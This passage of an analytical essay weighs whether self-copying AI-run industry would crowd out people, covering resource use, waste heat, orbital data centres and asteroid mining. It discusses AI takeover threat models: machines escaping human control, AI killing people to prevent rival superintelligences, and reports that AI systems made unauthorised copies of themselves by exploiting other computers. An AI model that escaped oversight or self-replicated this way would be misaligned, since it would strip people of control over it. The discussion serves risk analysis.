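Suppose an AI that wants to protect people runs thousands of factories. After a software update, some of them start ordering more spare parts than they need. These factories break down less often, so the AI copies their software to others. Hoarding spreads without anyone choosing it, and the extra parts require more mines. The theory predicts that changes like this would accumulate until the AI's concern for people no longer affected what the factories did. *Lenses of Control*, a follow-up, calls growth an "implied attractor state", meaning a condition the system keeps drifting towards.

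Control often doesn't require prediction. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 °C without a weather forecast because it responds after the temperature changes. Similarly, an AI could inspect its factories and reverse the changes it didn't want, even though the theory is right that no AI could predict everything.

The main disagreement is over whether it could do this reliably enough. The summary says that proving no system could have enough control is beyond its scope. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, a supporter replied that people first had to spend time understanding the overall argument. The theory's central claim is that safe coexistence is impossible in principle, so the missing proof is a serious gap.

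### Error correction and the missing timescale

An AI would not need to catch every unwanted change as soon as it appeared. If a variant makes a fraction s more copies than normal, and inspectors remove a fraction d of the variants in each generation, their numbers change by a factor of

(1 + s)(1 − d)

A variant with a 10 per cent advantage dies out if inspectors remove more than about 9 per cent of its copies in each generation. The danger comes from variants that inspectors can't recognise, because they remove almost none of those copies. Inspection also gives an advantage to any variant that is harder to detect, so the AI would have to keep improving its inspection methods.

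In the discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, one reader pointed out that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates by using backups and safety margins. A supporter replied that failures happen wherever people forgot to look, citing the Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight despite the closer scrutiny that followed two earlier crashes. That is true, but airlines then grounded and inspected similar aircraft, so the failure led to a correction rather than a growing series of failures.

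Another supporter gives a stronger answer, which is that backups work well in aircraft partly because their software doesn't constantly change, whereas a superintelligence would keep learning and altering itself. More components would also create more ways to fail. But living bodies suggest that better control can make up for greater size. A whale has far more cells that could become cancerous than a mouse does, yet whales can live for decades without dying of cancer.

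Control would be easier if one AI managed all the copying. It could keep a master version of every design and check each new machine against it. If a thousand owners were competing, those who skipped this check might grow faster. The theory is supposed to cover both cases, but it is much more convincing when many owners compete.

It also gives no timescale. One reader suggested that the argument might hold only over infinite time, and the summary's author replied that it assumed neither infinite time nor periods too long to matter. But without rates for copying, errors and repairs, nobody can calculate whether the process would take ten years or ten million. In the example from Ely and Szentes's model, greater accuracy alone lengthened the takeover from thousands of generations to hundreds of thousands.

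Even if machines need conditions that would kill living things, the two could share a planet if the machines kept their poisons contained. Chip factories use temperatures and chemicals that would kill people, but only inside sealed equipment. Supporters of the incompatibility claim reply that people protect nature partly because they depend on it, and machines would not. This explains why machines might do less to limit pollution, but it doesn't prove that they would pollute every place where anything lived.

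### Bred or feral machines

Biologists disagree about how close AI is to evolving on its own. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens without human control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they expect that an AI that copied itself efficiently would eventually divert resources that people need to survive. It would not have to be as intelligent as people to do this, just as the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

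They also warn that imperfect attempts to stop AI from reproducing would favour the systems best able to escape, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Farmers have bred animals that are easier to control, but companies select AI for greater intelligence, which could make it harder to control.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry disputes this in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, noting that chess programs have surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. He argues that people still decide which AI systems to keep and mostly prefer helpful ones. He was partly answering Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which treats competition between AI companies as a form of natural selection. But in *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs reproducing without supervision could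 be a grave danger.

Boudry expects that an AI's escape would start an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accept that this behaviour did not evolve, but say it could allow evolution to begin. Such copying weakens Boudry's claim that people still control all reproduction.

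Escaped software would still be far from competing for farmland. It could steal computing time and money, but existing computers would limit how many copies could run. To spread further, it would have to get people or robots to build more computers and power stations, and factories are much easier to find than files. Competition over land and metals depends mainly on whether machines could run a complete supply chain that nobody could switch off.

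### The energy in the biosphere

A sufficiently powerful AI might take resources deliberately, even without hostility towards people. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares considers an AI that doesn't care about living things at all. He argues that it could use the energy in space and also burn the biosphere, as long as this released more energy than it took. He is replying to the common suggestion that such an AI would ignore the Earth because space contains so much more energy.

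He recalls, without having checked, that burning everything alive on a square metre releases about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight there. This is about right for an average square metre of land. All living things have an estimated mass of 1.1 trillion tonnes, excluding water, so burning them would release about 20,000 exajoules. That would supply the world's present energy use for about 30 years, but the Earth absorbs that much energy from sunlight in two days, and coal resources contain nearly 30 times as much.

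Machines would gain more energy by replacing a forest with solar panels than by burning it. At 8 watts per square metre, each square metre of panels would produce more energy in about seven months than the one-time release from burning the living things on an average square metre of land. The energy in plants and animals is therefore a small extra reason to clear land that machines might want anyway.

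Soares also argues that an indifferent AI might surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) and leave the Earth to freeze, or might kill people to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. The second possibility matters more in the near term, because it could arise long before any AI could build around the Sun.

### Earth's share of sunlight

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, calculates what it would cost to leave a gap in a Dyson sphere for the Earth. Sunlight spreads out over a sphere, so the Earth's share is

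(Earth's radius / (2 × distance from the Sun))^2

Earth has a radius of 6,400 kilometres and is 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so it receives about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's light, or less than a two-billionth. Yudkowsky compares this with the wealth of Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion. The same share of his fortune would be $77, but Arnault would not give someone $77 just because he could easily afford it. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people would keep this sunlight either, because they might be unable to produce anything from it that was worth as much to the AI as the sunlight.

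The argument applies only to AI that keeps wanting more energy. Yudkowsky expects companies to build this kind because they want AI that works persistently on hard problems. If an AI escaped into the woods with one small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developers would consider it a failure and build another. But a company might build a persistent AI that stopped when it finished a task, so a persistent AI wouldn't necessarily keep wanting more energy.

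Yudkowsky describes his point as narrow. It refutes the claim that people would be safe simply because the solar system is large, but it does not show that an AI would have no concern for people, which he argues elsewhere.

### How little concern would be enough

In a reply to Soares, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that even very slight concern for people could be enough for an AI to spare them. He guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only a trillionth to a billionth. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. For a civilisation that expected to last 10 billion years, that is less than one part in 100 billion.

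A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and humanity would spend far more than that on many causes that most people hardly think about. Christiano therefore expects even a weak preference for sparing people to outweigh what an AI would gain by taking the Earth. He adds that an AI might instead dislike people slightly.

Soares answers that making an AI care even a little, and keep caring as it became more capable, would be almost as hard as giving it good values in general. An AI that cared about something like people might also replace them with a version it preferred. Neither he nor Christiano has direct evidence about what a superintelligence would prefer, so both rely mostly on judgement.

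Others who care about humanity could also give an AI a reason to spare it. Christiano suggests that an AI might cooperate in case another civilisation would reward it. Soares accepts that an AI might sell records of human minds to aliens, but doesn't think this is what people mean when they ask whether an AI would leave them alone.

The economist Robin Hanson has argued that if people and robots use the same legal system, robots will hesitate to seize human property because doing so could threaten their own. This protection would work best if many AI systems of similar strength relied on the courts to settle their disputes. It would be weaker if one system was strong enough to ignore all the others, or if the AI systems could set up separate courts that excluded people.

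Conflict also uses up resources. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed letting AI systems own property and make contracts, so that they would have more to gain from peace. But the prospect of a fight deters an AI only while people can do serious damage. Christiano thinks a very powerful AI could protect itself from people using much less than a trillionth of its resources. It would then have one less reason to kill people, but they could no longer threaten it.

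Christiano considers conflict between AI systems the most likely cause of human extinction after an AI takeover. A month's delay makes almost no difference over billions of years, but it could decide a war. In an economy growing at a rate of 0.59 a year, an owner who paused for a month to protect habitats would fall 5 per cent behind a rival who didn't. For the same reason, he thinks climate damage from rapid industrialisation is a more plausible danger to people than a Dyson sphere.

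Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent. Another participant estimated a one-in-three chance that it would kill everyone, but later thought this was too high. These numbers are personal guesses, not the results of a model.

An AI's concern for people might not protect other species. Yudkowsky calculates that all human bodies together run on about 800 gigawatts. The sunlight that falls on the Earth provides about 200,000 times as much. Growing people's food would take several times the energy their bodies use, but an AI could still supply it all with far less than the energy in that sunlight. Forests and coral reefs need the sunlight itself, so an AI with very little concern for living things might keep people alive in sealed buildings and let most wild species die.

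### Waste heat as a reason to leave

In the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman, a researcher, expects waste heat to be the hardest physical limit on a machine economy on Earth. He thinks this would create pressure to move into space, where solar energy and minerals are more abundant. Computer chips would be among the easiest things to move, because they could send their results back by radio. According to Shulman, the rest of the solar system has about 2 billion times as much solar energy and capacity to lose heat as Earth.

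Shulman suggests that the Earth could support about a million watts per person, enough to run 50,000 computers as efficient as the human brain. The total would be about 8,000 TW. Even if solar panels added only half a unit of heat for each unit of electricity, as in the earlier farmland example, generating this much power would warm the Earth by about 6.5 °C. Panels producing 8 watts per square metre would need to cover twice the planet's surface. Shulman assumes much more efficient panels, but his figure is still far above what would leave the climate and most habitats intact.

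But machine owners don't pay for the heat they release, and their machines can tolerate it, so they might not find it worthwhile to leave Earth until long after the heat had seriously harmed people. A tax or cap on heat would make them leave sooner.

### Data centres in orbit

Some companies already want to put data centres in space, mainly to get more electricity. In November 2025 Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, a powerful AI chip. In the same month Google announced Project Suncatcher, under which it planned to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres. These were experiments and plans, and the largest data centres remained on the ground.

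Sunlight is stronger above the atmosphere, and a satellite in the right orbit is almost never in the Earth's shadow. Panels that turn 22 per cent of sunlight into electricity produce about 300 watts per square metre in such an orbit. A data centre using 1 GW would need about 3.3 square kilometres of panels, compared with 125 square kilometres for solar farms on the ground.

Cooling is harder, because space has no air or water to carry heat away. A satellite has to radiate its heat from large panels. The area they need is

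area = power / (2εσT^4)

Here ε measures how well the surface radiates, σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10^-8), T is the temperature in kelvin, and the factor of 2 accounts for both sides radiating. At 27 °C, with ε at 0.9, a 1 GW data centre would need about 1.2 square kilometres of radiators, plus some extra because they absorb heat from the Sun and the Earth. Running the radiators at 77 °C would almost halve the area, but hotter chips fail sooner.

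Launch costs are the biggest obstacle now. Suppose a satellite weighs 10 kilograms for each kilowatt it supplies, which is lighter than most current designs, and lasts five years. At $1,500 a kilogram, roughly the advertised price for a large SpaceX rocket, launching it costs $3,000 per kilowatt per year of use. On Earth, a kilowatt of electricity costs about $530 a year at $60 per MWh. The launch alone would cost more than that until the price fell to about $260 a kilogram. Google's researchers thought launch prices might reach $200 a kilogram by the mid-2030s.

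Repairs would add to the cost. If 5 per cent of the chips failed each year and nobody could replace them, only 77 per cent would still work after five years. Radiation also damages chips and corrupts data. Robots might eventually do repairs in orbit, but they would need spare parts from Earth until factories in space could make them.

Orbital data centres may become attractive before they are cheap, because they avoid local planning disputes and the wait for a grid connection. If more states followed New York and Texas in restricting data centres, companies would have another reason to put them in orbit. Rules that protect land on Earth could therefore help move some computing off it, although the satellites and rockets would still use Earth's metals.

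### Asteroids and cheaper resources nearby

Asteroids contain huge amounts of metal, but bringing it to Earth is very expensive. NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission cost about $1 billion and returned 122 grams of rock and dust from an asteroid in 2023. A commercial mine would be far more efficient, but it would have to compete with copper that sells for about $12.50 a kilogram.

Asteroid metal would be much more valuable to factories in space than on Earth. If launching a kilogram of steel from Earth cost $1,500, a factory in orbit could pay almost that much for a kilogram of asteroid steel. Asteroid mines would therefore probably supply industry in space long before they eased any shortage on Earth.

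The energy required doesn't rule out such an industry. Lifting a kilogram out of the Earth's gravity takes about 63 megajoules in theory, half as much as Skinner's estimate for producing a kilogram of copper from typical ore, though real rockets need much more. Extracting a kilogram of copper from ordinary rock would take about 56,000 megajoules, so asteroids could become the better source if miners exhausted the ores on Earth.

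Until then, builders would have little reason to go into space for something they could get more cheaply nearby. In the earlier comparison with wheat, a hectare of solar panels produced 700 MWh a year and cost $18,000 a year apart from land. If electricity in space cost $60 per MWh, machine owners would pay that price on Earth too, provided they could do the same work in either place. A solar company could then earn $42,000 a hectare each year and pay up to $24,000 of it in rent, while the wheat farmer could pay only $200.

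| Cost of electricity in space, per MWh | Most a solar company could pay for a hectare of farmland |
|---|---|
| $100 | $52,000 |
| $60 | $24,000 |
| $30 | $3,000 |
| $26 | $200 |

The solar system's abundant energy would keep machines off the farmer's field only if electricity in space cost less than about $26 per MWh or wheat became much more expensive. Even above that price, cheaper space power would help by limiting how high rents could rise.

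Machine owners could expand into space and keep using the Earth, just as a company can open a factory abroad and keep its old one. Space could provide room for many more doublings. An energy supply 2 billion times as large would allow 31, which would take about 36 years at a growth rate of 0.59 a year. The first factories in space would need chips, rockets and fuel from Earth, so early expansion could increase demand for resources here.

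Governments could make space the cheaper choice by banning solar farms on cropland or charging owners for the land they used and the heat they produced. In the example with space power at $60, a charge of $24,000 a hectare would make a solar company indifferent between cropland and space, even if the land were free. But a machine owner who could ignore property law could also ignore the charge.
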